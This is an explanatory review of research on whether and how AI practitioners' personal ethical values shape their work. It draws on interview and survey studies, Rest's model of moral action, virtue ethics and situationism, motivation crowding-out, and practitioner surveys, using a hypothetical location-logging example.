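# How the personal ethical values of practitioners shape AI development

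## The claim that personal values guide AI development

Researchers use the term "practitioner" for anyone whose job helps to build an AI system, such as an engineer, data scientist, designer, tester or product manager. Practitioners make many decisions that affect users, including which data to collect and how long to keep it, which errors to look for before release, and what to tell users about a system's weaknesses. Some of these decisions follow from an employer's instructions or the law. Others depend on the practitioner's own judgment, and many practitioners say that their personal values guide those decisions. Personal values are a person's lasting beliefs about what is good or right, independent of any job description. Research on this subject is part of responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar aims in AI products.

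### The Chalmers and Gothenburg study

Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) state the claim most directly in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. These software engineering researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg interviewed seven practitioners for 45 to 75 minutes each and collected 51 questionnaire responses, then asked four industry experts to validate their conclusions. The interviewees all had at least five years' experience. Their jobs ranged from software engineer to head of AI development, and their employers ranged in size from ten people to about 10,000.

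The study's main conclusion about values is that moral integrity and a wish to contribute to society can shape professional practice in any role or line of business. Rani and colleagues do not define moral integrity, which means acting on one's own moral standards even when that is to one's disadvantage or nobody is checking. Their evidence includes a machine learning engineer at a ten-person company who said his reason for talking about ethics in AI "purely comes from my personal views".

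A software engineer at a much larger company said, "I am always the first user of the software that I built." He explained that he puts himself in the client's position and thinks about how he would want a company to capture and use his own data. Rani and colleagues regard this habit as crucial to making software that is ethical, easy to use and protective of privacy.

The study also distinguishes internal from external motivation. People are internally motivated when they do something because they endorse it, for example because they think users deserve to be able to trust the product. External motivation comes from a law, an order, a reward or a penalty. Rani and colleagues give the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an example of external motivation, and they conclude that practitioners need to balance the two kinds. They do not support this conclusion with an interview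 quotation or survey result, so it is closer to advice than to a finding.

The questionnaire results were consistent with the interviews. On a five-point scale, most respondents reported that their personal values strongly influenced their work. Most also reported that their values closely matched their employer's, which makes the first result harder to interpret. A developer who cares about privacy and works for a company that requires it would have to protect users' data anyway, and a rating scale cannot separate the effect of the developer's values from the effect of the company's requirement.

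The sample is small and not random. Rani and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of interviewees through their own industrial contacts, and found survey respondents through contacts, online forums and referrals. Only 14 of the respondents, about 27.5%, worked in both software and AI development. The engineer who is always his own first user also gave software rather than AI as his main area of expertise. The researchers stopped at seven interviews because they had reached saturation, meaning the last interview yielded no new insights. That is a reasonable ground to stop looking for themes within one network of contacts, but it gives no estimate of how common each theme is elsewhere.

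All of this evidence is also self-reported. Respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, a tendency known as social desirability bias, and questions about one's own morals are more prone to it than most. Rani and colleagues list this bias among the threats to their study's validity. They kept the answers anonymous, which should reduce respondents' fear of how an employer would react, but perhaps not their wish to think well of themselves. In the validation interviews, the researchers presented their findings to the four experts and discussed whether they held in practice. All four agreed that personal values guide their decisions, particularly on data privacy and client confidentiality, but their agreement does little to rule out the bias because few people would say otherwise about themselves.

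The same study contains evidence against a strong version of its claim. In participants' accounts of their work, organisational factors, economic pressure and regulation often limited how far they could act on their values, and Rani and colleagues conclude that organisations can override personal ethics. The wider literature supports this conclusion. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that more than 120 mention companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

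### The GDPR in brief

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs how organisations use personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It has applied since 25 May 2018, according to the Council of the EU's *The general data protection regulation*, and it covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It gives individuals rights over their data, including rights to see, correct and erase it. It also requires organisations to practise data protection by design, which means building privacy safeguards into a system from the start, among other duties. The maximum fine for breaching the law's basic principles or individuals' rights is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a second group of breaches, which includes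 failures of data protection by design, the maximum is €10 million or 2%. National authorities can also reprimand a company or ban it from processing data, as the European Commission explains in *What if my company/organisation fails to comply with the data protection rules?* Most of these duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data. This is normally the company, so individual engineers encounter the GDPR mainly through their employer's instructions. The law is being revised. In October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

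### Four claims in one

The statement that personal values guide AI development combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. For instance, an engineer might act on conscience every day and still have no effect on what the company sells. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, so it helps to consider them separately.

If values affect individual decisions, two engineers with the same skills, pay and instructions but different values should sometimes build different things. To show this, a researcher needs separate measures of people's values and their decisions. Rani and colleagues have only the respondents' own estimates of the link between the two, and even people who answer honestly can misjudge why they did something.

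Rani and colleagues write that one person's values have "transformative potential" within a company. But an engineer may decline to record users' messages and a colleague may add the recording a month later, so evidence for this claim has to trace a concern from the person who raised it to the released product. Published findings differ on where individuals have influence most easily. Rani and colleagues suggest that ethics may be more integral to the culture of small companies, while Deng and colleagues found that startups have more trouble than large technology companies getting organisational support for responsible AI. Both could be right, since a founder's values may spread through a ten-person firm that can't afford to test its product for bias.

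**Imagining oneself as the user protects users.** The engineer who is his own first user relies on this assumption. Testing the system himself probably helps him catch problems he shares with his users, such as a confusing consent form. It is a weaker safeguard when the harm depends on who the user is. A developer whose own speech the system recognises well has no reason to notice that it fails on other accents. Deng and colleagues also report that practitioners' priorities for responsible AI often differ from those of end users. Testing this claim therefore requires evidence of what happens to users, not just of a developer's sincerity.

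Legal duties can support personal values. A developer who already cares about privacy may finally persuade a manager by citing the GDPR, and Deng and colleagues found that practitioners frequently cite regulatory risk to win support for responsible AI work. But a legal duty might also displace a personal one, so that people stop thinking about the user once they have completed the form. Motivation researchers call this crowding out, which happens when an outside reward, rule or penalty weakens internal motivation. When Rani and colleagues asked how AI regulations affected respondents' work, a notable number said that regulation made it easier, while others found it a hindrance or saw no substantial effect. To distinguish support from displacement, a study would have to compare what people do with and without the legal duty, and ideally establish what they cared about before it took effect.

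### What evidence exists

Deng and colleagues give the clearest picture of how much research there is and of what kind. They searched databases in computer science and other fields, followed citations from the papers they found, and kept peer-reviewed studies of AI practitioners in industry. Their search ended in August 2025. The field is young and grew quickly. They found two studies from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Some methods are used far more than others.

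| Method | Studies that used it | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | – |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | – |

Many studies used more than one method, so the counts overlap. Of the 26 that held workshops, 18 also conducted interviews.

An interview can show how a practitioner reasons, how they experienced a decision and which obstacles came up. One well-documented case is enough to establish that something happens, such as a developer's objection stopping a feature. Interviews are a poor guide to how often it happens, and their accuracy depends on the speaker's memory and candour.

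Surveys can estimate how common a belief is and compare groups, such as engineers and the general public, if the sample resembles the population. Sample sizes in this literature vary widely, and several studies reached as many as 1,000 people. A larger sample reduces random error but not social desirability bias, because its respondents are just as likely to give answers that make them look good.

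In a workshop, practitioners work through a task together, often with a tool or checklist that researchers want to improve. This is a good way to learn how people with different jobs argue about an ethical problem, and where a proposed remedy doesn't fit their work. But the organisers set aside time for the problem that an ordinary working week may not allow, so good conduct in a workshop is weak evidence that practitioners will behave well under a deadline.

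Contextual inquiry means watching people do their own work and asking them questions while they do it. It can expose a gap between what practitioners say and what they do, which neither an interview nor a survey can do alone. However, the observer's presence may change behaviour, and access is hard to get because companies want to keep outsiders away from unreleased products. Only three of the 161 studies used this method, which is very few for a field whose central question is how practitioners act.

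A controlled experiment places participants in different conditions, ideally at random, so that the researcher can attribute a difference in their behaviour to the condition. This is the strongest way to establish a cause. Researchers cannot change a person's morals for an experiment, but they can vary a reminder of an ethical code, a rule, or the wording of a task, and examine whether developers then write different software. The tasks are usually short and nobody's job depends on the result, so an effect in an experiment may shrink or disappear inside a company.

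The available methods are therefore rather poorly suited to testing the four claims. All four are about causes, but about two thirds of the studies rely at least partly on interviews. Interviews can still provide evidence against a causal claim, for example when many practitioners describe raising a concern and losing the argument. Practitioners' accounts of failure also deserve somewhat more trust than their accounts of acting well because they are less flattering, although blaming an employer can also make the speaker look good.

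Some of the shortage comes from the review's scope. Deng and colleagues left out research on general software engineering, so their counts omit experiments with ordinary developers, even where those developers faced the same choices about personal data. They also included only research with human participants, which excludes the public record of engineers who resigned or refused to work on a project. Such cases are few and are weak evidence about the typical practitioner, but unlike questionnaire answers, they involve people who gave something up for a principle.

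Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that meet its criteria. They therefore know the field in detail, but they are also assessing a literature they helped write, about an industry that employs most of them.

There is also a gap in research on the companies that now attract most attention. Most of the 161 studies deal with older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify, and do not focus specifically on generative AI, which produces text, images or software. Deng and colleagues call for research inside leading AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They think the speed and stakes of the work there may create different pressures and lines of responsibility, and that it is unclear whether existing findings about organisations apply.

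## Theories of how values lead to action

A developer can hold sincere values and still build something that conflicts with them. Psychologists, philosophers and economists explain this differently, and each explanation implies a different remedy.

### Rest's four steps

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest argued that a moral act depends on four components, which *Putting the Pieces Back Together* defines as sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. Sensitivity means recognising a moral problem and how an action could lead to harm. Judgment means deciding which action is most justifiable. Motivation is a person's degree of commitment to that action, and character means carrying it out and persisting with it. In *Assessing Ethical Skills* (2009), Narvaez, who also wrote about the model with Rest, labels the last two "focus" and "action". These names are perhaps clearer, since "character"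 in Rest's sense is much narrower than in ordinary speech.

Suppose a developer works on an app that uses AI to transcribe meetings. A product manager asks her to log each user's precise location whenever the app opens. Transcription does not require this data, but the manager thinks it might turn out to be useful.

A developer asked to log users' locations first has to notice that the request raises a moral question. It probably reaches her as one line in a list of tasks, and she may think only about battery life and storage. For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) interviewed 40 developers in 2022 and found that they very often regarded their choices as purely technical. Only three of the 40 said they knew nothing of the ethics debates in their field, so ignorance of AI ethics does not explain this. A developer may have read a good deal about biased facial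 recognition and still not see that a violent former partner could get into a user's account and read the location log.

If she does notice, she has to judge what is right. She could decide fairly quickly by applying data minimisation, the principle of collecting only the data that one can justify. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) treats this as a practice that follows from duty, even when a shortcut might improve performance. But she may hesitate if she also thinks that users accepted the terms of service, or that location could help to detect stolen accounts. This kind of uncertainty is common. Griffin and colleagues interviewed developers, 27 of whom said that in the previous five years they had been unsure what the ethical choice was while working with a dataset or a model. Nine said there was nowhere to go for help, and nobody had consulted an ethics code or said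 they would.

The practitioner then has to put her judgment ahead of other aims, such as meeting a Friday release deadline or not seeming difficult before a pay review. She may put one of these aims first even though her values haven't changed. Rating scales are particularly uninformative about this step, because a respondent can rate privacy as very important without considering what she would give up for it.

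Finally, she has to carry the decision through. This could mean explaining her objection, proposing an alternative and keeping the log out of the product when another team asks for it next quarter. Her manager may overrule her. Griffin and colleagues call it "ethical distress" when a developer knows the right course but cannot take it. They heard about such cases less often than about real dilemmas.

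How far developers can act on their values depends on decisions that other people have already made. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) divides decisions about software into four levels. Society settles what is legal and acceptable, management chooses the business model, a project team sets the requirements, and the developers decide how to meet them. For example, developers have no say in whether their company builds a care robot that uses video to interact with patients, but they may be able to design it so that it never needs to store the video. Similarly, if the transcription app developer's manager only wants to know which countries users are in, she can record the country and discard the rest of the location data. She can't do that if the company plans to sell the data, but Gogoll and colleagues think she then has a duty to check whether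 the people above her have overlooked the privacy issue.

The four steps need not occur in this order. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* describes feedback between them, so people may fail to act because they refuse to recognise the issue. A developer who expects to lose the argument about the log has a reason to decide that it is a technical detail. Rest's model is therefore more useful as a list of places where a value can fail to affect conduct than as a description of how people think. It also helps explain why one remedy is rarely enough. A course on privacy may help developers notice a problem, but it does not give them more time to fix it before release.

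### Virtues for AI practitioners

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, puts a person's character before rules or consequences. A virtue is a lasting disposition to feel, judge and act well. People acquire virtues by deliberately practicing them until acting well becomes a habit.

Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, applies this tradition to people who build AI. Until then, AI ethics had mostly produced lists of principles, such as fairness and transparency. Hagendorff objects that breaking a principle has few or no consequences and that knowing about ethics has little influence on behaviour. Among other evidence, he cites an experiment in which an ethics code had no observed effect on developers' decisions. He proposes starting with practitioners' motives instead. To select the virtues, he took the principles that recur in published guidelines, asked which disposition would motivate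 a practitioner to satisfy each one without outside pressure, and arrived at four dispositions that covered them all.

- **Justice** is the disposition to treat people without prejudice or favouritism. It supports work on biased data, and also a willingness to ask whether it is fair to use AI in a given setting at all.
- **Honesty** includes disclosing where training data came from, explaining how a system works and admitting mistakes.
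- **Responsibility** means feeling answerable for the outcome, even when the work is divided among so many people that nobody seems to be in charge.
- **Care** is a sense of other people's needs and the will to address them. Hagendorff connects it with safety and privacy.

All four values apply to the location log. Care would lead the developer to think about how the data could harm a user, and responsibility would keep her from assuming that the legal department is handling the risk. Honesty would make her want users to know about the log. Justice might lead her to realise that location records are most dangerous to people who visit a clinic, a mosque or a lawyer's office.

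Hagendorff adds two supporting virtues because good motives often fail under pressure. Prudence, or practical wisdom, includes awareness of one's own biases. People overrate their own ethics and find ways to set aside their standards, for instance by giving tracking a neutral name such as "telemetry" or by attributing a decision to the group. Fortitude is the courage to act on one's convictions despite deadlines, financial incentives, colleagues and superiors. One of Hagendorff's examples is a practitioner who insists on piloting a risky product when managers want to release it as soon as possible.

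This account is attractive because dispositions can cover cases that no rule foresaw. A caring developer would question the location log even if her company's guidelines did not mention location. Hagendorff writes that a just person will "automatically" be motivated to help produce non-discriminatory outputs, but a just developer who lacks suitable test data can still release a biased model. Hagendorff also chose the virtues to fit the guidelines, so the close fit between them gives the account less support than it seems to, and it does not show whether virtuous practitioners build better systems.

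Empirical work on this question has barely begun. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) reports on a session with seven employees of a bank in the Netherlands who had worked with AI systems for monitoring transactions. For about two and a half hours, a facilitator led them through a dilemma from their own work and the question of how far they wanted a machine to go in tracking down crime. Wilders and colleagues conclude that the participants came to a more refined understanding of the virtues, and that practical wisdom can develop in a group as well as in an individual. Because their data are the minutes of this one session, they are evidence of how people talk about virtue but not of what they later build.

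### The situationist objection

Some philosophers doubt that character explains much of what people do. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, argues for situationism, the view that differences in behaviour depend more on people's situations than on their dispositions. His opening example is an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth at a shopping plaza. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin slot helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not found a dime.

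Other well-known experiments support the same conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). When people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room, 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority figure told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In one version, 65% continued to the highest level.

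The argument depends on how much a morally trivial detail mattered, not on people behaving badly, since most of those who found a dime behaved well. If compassion were a common trait that operated across very different situations, a dime should not have made such a difference. Doris concludes that "people typically lack character" in this demanding sense, but he accepts that they have local traits, which are stable within a narrow kind of situation. A developer might be reliably careful with medical records in a project that has a privacy reviewer, but careless with location data in a rushed prototype. If Doris is right, a company that wants better conduct should pay more attention to deadlines and reviewers than to its employees' characters.

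Defenders of virtue ethics dispute both the evidence and what follows from it. The dime experiment had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. The laboratory emergencies may also be unrepresentative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis of 219 street-camera recordings of aggression in three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of cases. This is only limited support for character, because on average fewer than four of the 16 bystanders present intervened. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had also argued that ordinary people wrongly explain behaviour by character all the time. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke finds good reasons to doubt that the laboratory results carry over to everyday judgments of people.

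The most common defence of virtue ethics is that virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought, and a theory about how people should be isn't false just because few people are that way. Others argue that virtue requires practical wisdom, so conduct that looks inconsistent may make sense given a person's own values and plans. Badhwar, in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, points out that almost every ethical theory requires people to act for the right reasons. If people seldom do, that is as much a problem for theories based on principles as for those based on virtues.

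These replies may save virtue ethics as a philosophical theory, but they help less with getting responsible AI from a large workforce. If virtue is rare, a company cannot rely on most of its developers having it. Hagendorff's answer is that developers need fortitude, which is meant to withstand the pressures that situationists describe, but this does not establish that training can produce it.

The philosopher Mark Alfano takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that most people lack robust virtues but argues for attributing virtues to them anyway, because adults become more generous when others tell them they are generous. In *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, he suggests using situational influences to help people simulate virtue. A variation of Milgram's experiment may show how this could work in a company. When two authority figures gave contradictory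 orders, participants stopped almost immediately. By analogy, a developer with moderately strong values might object to the location log if a company lawyer had already questioned it, but otherwise say nothing.

### How an outside rule can become one's own

A legal rule is also part of a developer's situation and may affect her motives as well as her behaviour. Aristotle thought most people avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties, not because it is disgraceful. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s, allows for several motives between these two.

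Deci and Ryan arrange motives by how far people experience an action as their own choice. With external regulation, the developer leaves out the location log because she fears a reprimand. With introjection, she leaves it out to avoid feeling guilty or ashamed. This pressure comes from within, but she has not really accepted the reason for the rule. With identification, she accepts that reason and regards privacy as important. With integration, the reason also fits with her other values and her view of herself as an engineer. Deci and Ryan reserve the term "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and few people would delete a logging function for that reason. Internal motivation is broader and also includes identification and integration.

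People who first follow a rule out of fear can come to endorse it, a process that Deci and Ryan call internalisation. They argue that it depends on three psychological needs: autonomy (a sense of choice), competence (a sense of being able to do the task) and relatedness (a connection with other people). A company that emails its developers a list of forbidden data fields and a warning about fines does little to meet these needs. Internalisation is more likely if a respected colleague explains how location records can harm users, the team can choose how to comply, and a tool makes compliance manageable. Whether developers follow an article of the GDPR from fear or conviction could therefore depend on how their company handles it.

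This complicates the advice from Rani and colleagues that practitioners should balance internal and external motivation, because external motivation can become internal. A developer who first minimised data because a lawyer told her to may now do it because she believes in it. A survey that asks only about her current motives would record her personal value but not the law's influence on it.

### When a rule weakens the motive

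The economist Bruno Frey argued that outside rewards and regulations crowd out internal motivation when people experience them as controlling, and can strengthen it when people experience them as supportive. If he is right, a penalty that feels controlling can make a person who already acts from conscience less reliable. A simple economic model adds motives together, so it predicts that the person would act at least as reliably with the penalty as without it.

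The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from day-care centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay when they were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (then about $2.70, compared with a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

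| Average late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Because the centres were chosen at random and the comparison group showed no increase, it is reasonable to attribute the change to the fine.

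Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for the fine's effect and say that their data cannot refute either. The first is that parents inferred from the fine that the worst consequence of lateness was 10 shekels. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they might previously have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not exploit, and the fine turned it into a service that they could buy. Only the second explanation involves crowding out, because in the first parents have better information but the same motives.

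The size of the incentive also seems to matter. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid participants a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and offered some groups an extra payment for each correct answer. The group offered the smallest extra payment, a tenth of a shekel, did worse than the group offered none. Gneezy and Rustichini also expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

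Fines often work as intended. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. In Israel at the time of the day-care study, the fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the fine for late parents. Drivers also knew that running a red light was an offence, so a higher fine was unlikely to make them see it as a service they could buy. Later studies of day-care fines have not consistently reproduced the Haifa result. Hagendorff cites that result in arguing that ethics programmes based on simple rewards and sanctions are "very likely to fail", but the effect of one small fine in one city is not enough to support such a broad claim.

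Migotti argues in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost* that penalties differ in kind from prices, even though both attach a cost to an action. Under the GDPR, for example, a company that pays a fine for unlawful processing has not bought permission to continue. Managers may still treat an expected fine as a cost of doing business, however, and crowding out depends on how people see a penalty.

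The comparison with developers is also limited because the parents who paid the fine gained the extra time themselves, whereas the company, not the developer, normally pays a GDPR fine. If the law weakens a developer's motive to protect privacy, a more likely reason is that she comes to see it as the compliance team's job.

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, a 2006 paper by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, describes another way incentives can backfire. People do good partly so that others will think well of them and they can think well of themselves. A reward or penalty makes it harder to tell whether someone acted from principle or for gain. A developer who voluntarily removes the location log earns a reputation for integrity, but once the company forbids such logs, removing it looks like obedience. She may then have less reason to remove it, even though she cares about users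 as much as before.

### A simplified model

A small model makes it possible to compare these effects. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Assume that a developer does some extra privacy work if

(1 − k)v + r + s ≥ c

Here v is a developer's inner motive, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across developers. The pressure from a rule is r, the value of a good reputation is s, the cost of the work is c, and the share of inner motive that the rule displaces is k. If c is 1 and s is 0.2, then without a rule a developer needs an inner motive of at least 0.8, so the most motivated 20% do the work.

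| Case | r | k | Inner motive needed | Developers who do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Weak rule, nothing displaced | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Weak rule, a quarter displaced | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 7% |
| Stronger rule, a quarter displaced | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 33% |

Under the weak rule with displacement, nobody new starts doing privacy work, and about two thirds of those who used to do it stop. For example, a developer whose inner motive is exactly 0.8 loses a quarter of it, or 0.2, and gains only 0.1 from the rule. A rule increases the amount of privacy work only if r is greater than k(c − s), which is 0.2 here. This is consistent with the idea that small penalties are the risky ones.

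Suppose the company then drops the rule but the displaced motive does not return. Even the most motivated developer now reaches only 0.95, so nobody does the work. The parents in Haifa did not go back to their earlier behaviour either, although the model does not explain why a motive would stay displaced.

The effect that Bénabou and Tirole described changes s, the value of reputation, instead of k. If a weak rule displaces no inner motive but reduces s from 0.2 to 0.05, the share falls to 15%, which is still below the level without a rule. Internalisation would make k negative. With k at −0.1 and s back at 0.2, the weak rule raises the share to 36%.

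The model assumes that every developer has noticed the issue and judged it correctly, and that her employer will let her act, so it covers only the third of Rest's steps. It gives everyone the same k, although a rule may offend one developer and reassure another. It holds c constant, although an important effect of a law may be that managers start allowing time for privacy work. It also assumes that motives are evenly spread. If many developers had an inner motive between 0.8 and 0.93, the weak rule with displacement would do much more damage than the table shows.

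To test the model, researchers would first have to measure developers' inner motive before a rule takes effect, for example by giving them an anonymous choice between a quick design and a slower one that protects users better. They could then introduce a rule for randomly selected teams and vary whether colleagues can see who did the work. If privacy work fell among developers whose choices nobody could see, that would count against the reputation explanation. Researchers could estimate c by recording the hours spent, and varying the chance of an inspection would help them estimate r. Withdrawing the rule would show whether the earlier behaviour returns. For the GDPR, inner motive before the rule is the hardest of these to measure, because many developers have never worked without the law.

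## What practitioners say in surveys

Several surveys of practitioners' values have had many more respondents than Rani and colleagues' questionnaire, which 51 people answered. Some researchers ask only what practitioners consider important. Others ask whether anyone at work listens to them, or what they would do under pressure, and these questions come closer to the later steps in Rest's model.

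### How practitioners rank values

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared practitioners with two other groups in the United States. The survey company Qualtrics recruited a sample of 743 members of the public that matched the US census in gender, age, race, region and household income. The second group was 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling data for AI models. The 175 practitioners came from an open call on Twitter (156) and mailing lists at a large technology company (19). After the researchers removed people who failed more than one attention check, 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners remained. The study appeared a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so it describes priorities in an earlier period of AI development.

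Participants first chose the five most important of 12 values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, social good, dignity, inclusiveness, solidarity and sustainability. They then rated some of these values for particular systems, such as one that a bank uses to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. Each value came with a short definition and a question such as "How important is it that the system respects people's privacy?" Finally, participants chose between conflicting values. For example, they said whether developers should collect less sensitive data if this made the system's predictions less accurate.

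Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers made similar choices, but fewer chose accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

Practitioners also rated most values, including fairness, lower than the public did. This is compatible with their choosing fairness more often, because picking five values forces people to choose among values they might all rate as extremely important. The differences were small. After adjusting for demographics and the type of system, Jakesch and colleagues found that practitioners rated accountability 0.10 lower and privacy 0.08 lower, on a scale where the reference group scored about 0.8 for both. All the factors together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation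 in ratings, so knowing that someone builds AI systems tells us little about how highly they rate privacy.

Part of the gap between practitioners and the public reflects who becomes a practitioner. Women and Black respondents gave most values higher ratings, but they made up only 40% and 2.2% of the practitioners, compared with 52% and 15% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. About 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and this explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Some of the practitioners' concern for fairness therefore seems to come from their politics rather than their profession. An open call on Twitter may also have attracted people already interested in the subject.

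Later research agrees more about privacy than about fairness. When values conflicted in the study by Jakesch and colleagues, all three groups generally put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports that Pant and colleagues later surveyed 100 AI practitioners and found that they were most familiar with privacy and data protection but had a limited understanding of fairness. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) invited software practitioners to describe ethical issues at their companies in their own words. Privacy came up in 42 of 164 coded answers, more than any other issue, while discrimination came up in at most five.

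These studies measured different things, which may explain their disagreement over fairness. A developer can rank fairness first without knowing how to test a model for bias or having noticed any discrimination in her employer's product. Privacy may be easier to recognise because there are concrete rules about what data a company can collect and keep.

An open call about AI ethics may attract people who already care about the subject. The European Social Survey avoids this weakness by interviewing random samples of each country's population about many subjects. *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) uses the survey's data from 2012 to 2020. The tech workers in it valued openness to change, individualism and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature), and gave less weight to conservative values. However, they were not a completely distinct group, nor a uniform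 one. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) reports that AI developers' values diverge significantly from the public's. Both findings could be right, since AI developers are a small part of the tech workforce.

How much practitioners' values vary is at least as important here as what they value on average. If they all held the same values, however strongly, replacing one engineer with another would make no difference to the product. Variation makes it possible for an individual's values to affect the product, but it does not show that they do.

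### Differences between jobs

In August and September 2024, Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, analysts, developers, testers, researchers and security specialists. They recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and posts on sites such as Reddit, LinkedIn and Kaggle. The Prolific participants had to use AI tools at least once a week, know common programming languages and work in a software-related industry. Of the 411 people who gave their location, 201 were in North America, 118 in Europe, 43 in Africa and only 16 in Asia. Asia is poorly covered in the wider literature too. Deng and colleagues found that only nine of their 161 studies included participants from there.

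The questions covered how familiar participants were with ethical principles and AI regulation, and what they did to reduce risks. Product managers, requirements analysts (who establish what a system needs to do) and researchers generally reported being more familiar with the principles. So did women and people who worked in government or at mid-sized companies. But familiarity varied more among people with the same job than between jobs.

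A person's job strongly predicted what they did about ethics. Managers and requirements analysts often wrote ethics guidelines into the development process and led risk assessments. Developers checked a model's outputs and tested how well it performed for different populations. Security and privacy staff mainly used traditional measures such as encryption and access control.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that personal values guide AI development. A tester and a manager who care equally about users will still do different things because their employer gives them different tasks. But values may influence practice earlier, when people choose their jobs. Someone who cares about users' rights may prefer to become a product manager, and a survey taken at a single point in time would then make the effect of that person's values look like an effect of the job.

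Baldwin and colleagues also found that the best predictor of familiarity with ethical principles was familiarity with AI governance initiatives, particularly the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It is not clear which comes first. A developer may learn about fairness in a compliance course, or read about the AI Act because she already cares about fairness.

### Whether practitioners feel heard

Olson and colleagues surveyed 217 practitioners from more than 100 companies. The sample covers software in general, and only 14% were data scientists, so the results apply only in part to AI. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific in August 2024 and again in January 2025, when they sought more women, people of colour and people from the Global South (in this sample, mostly Africa). Participants had to answer basic technical questions, such as identifying a programming language from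 a list. The researchers defined an ethical concern as any software practice, decision or feature that could harm society or users.

By this definition, 123 of the 217 (57%) reported ethical issues in their employer's software. Olson and colleagues then asked these people whether they felt their employer had valued their opinions on the issues, and what happened when they tried to address them. Not everyone answered every question.

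| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that their opinions on ethical issues were valued | 75 of 123 | 61% |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 30 of 121 | 25% |
| Rarely or never gave their views to senior colleagues | 23 of 122 | 19% |
| Said that their views rarely or never influenced the product | 31 of 116 | 27% |

Most of these practitioners therefore spoke up at least some of the time and thought it had some effect. But the question about influence does not distinguish large effects from small ones. A tester who persuaded her team to fix the colour contrast on a menu could give the same answer as a developer who stopped the company from selling users' data.

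People who gave their views more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.585 (1 is a perfect match). Olson and colleagues suggest that practitioners speak up less once their employer has ignored them. It could also be that persistent people win more arguments, or that some companies make it easier both to object and to succeed.

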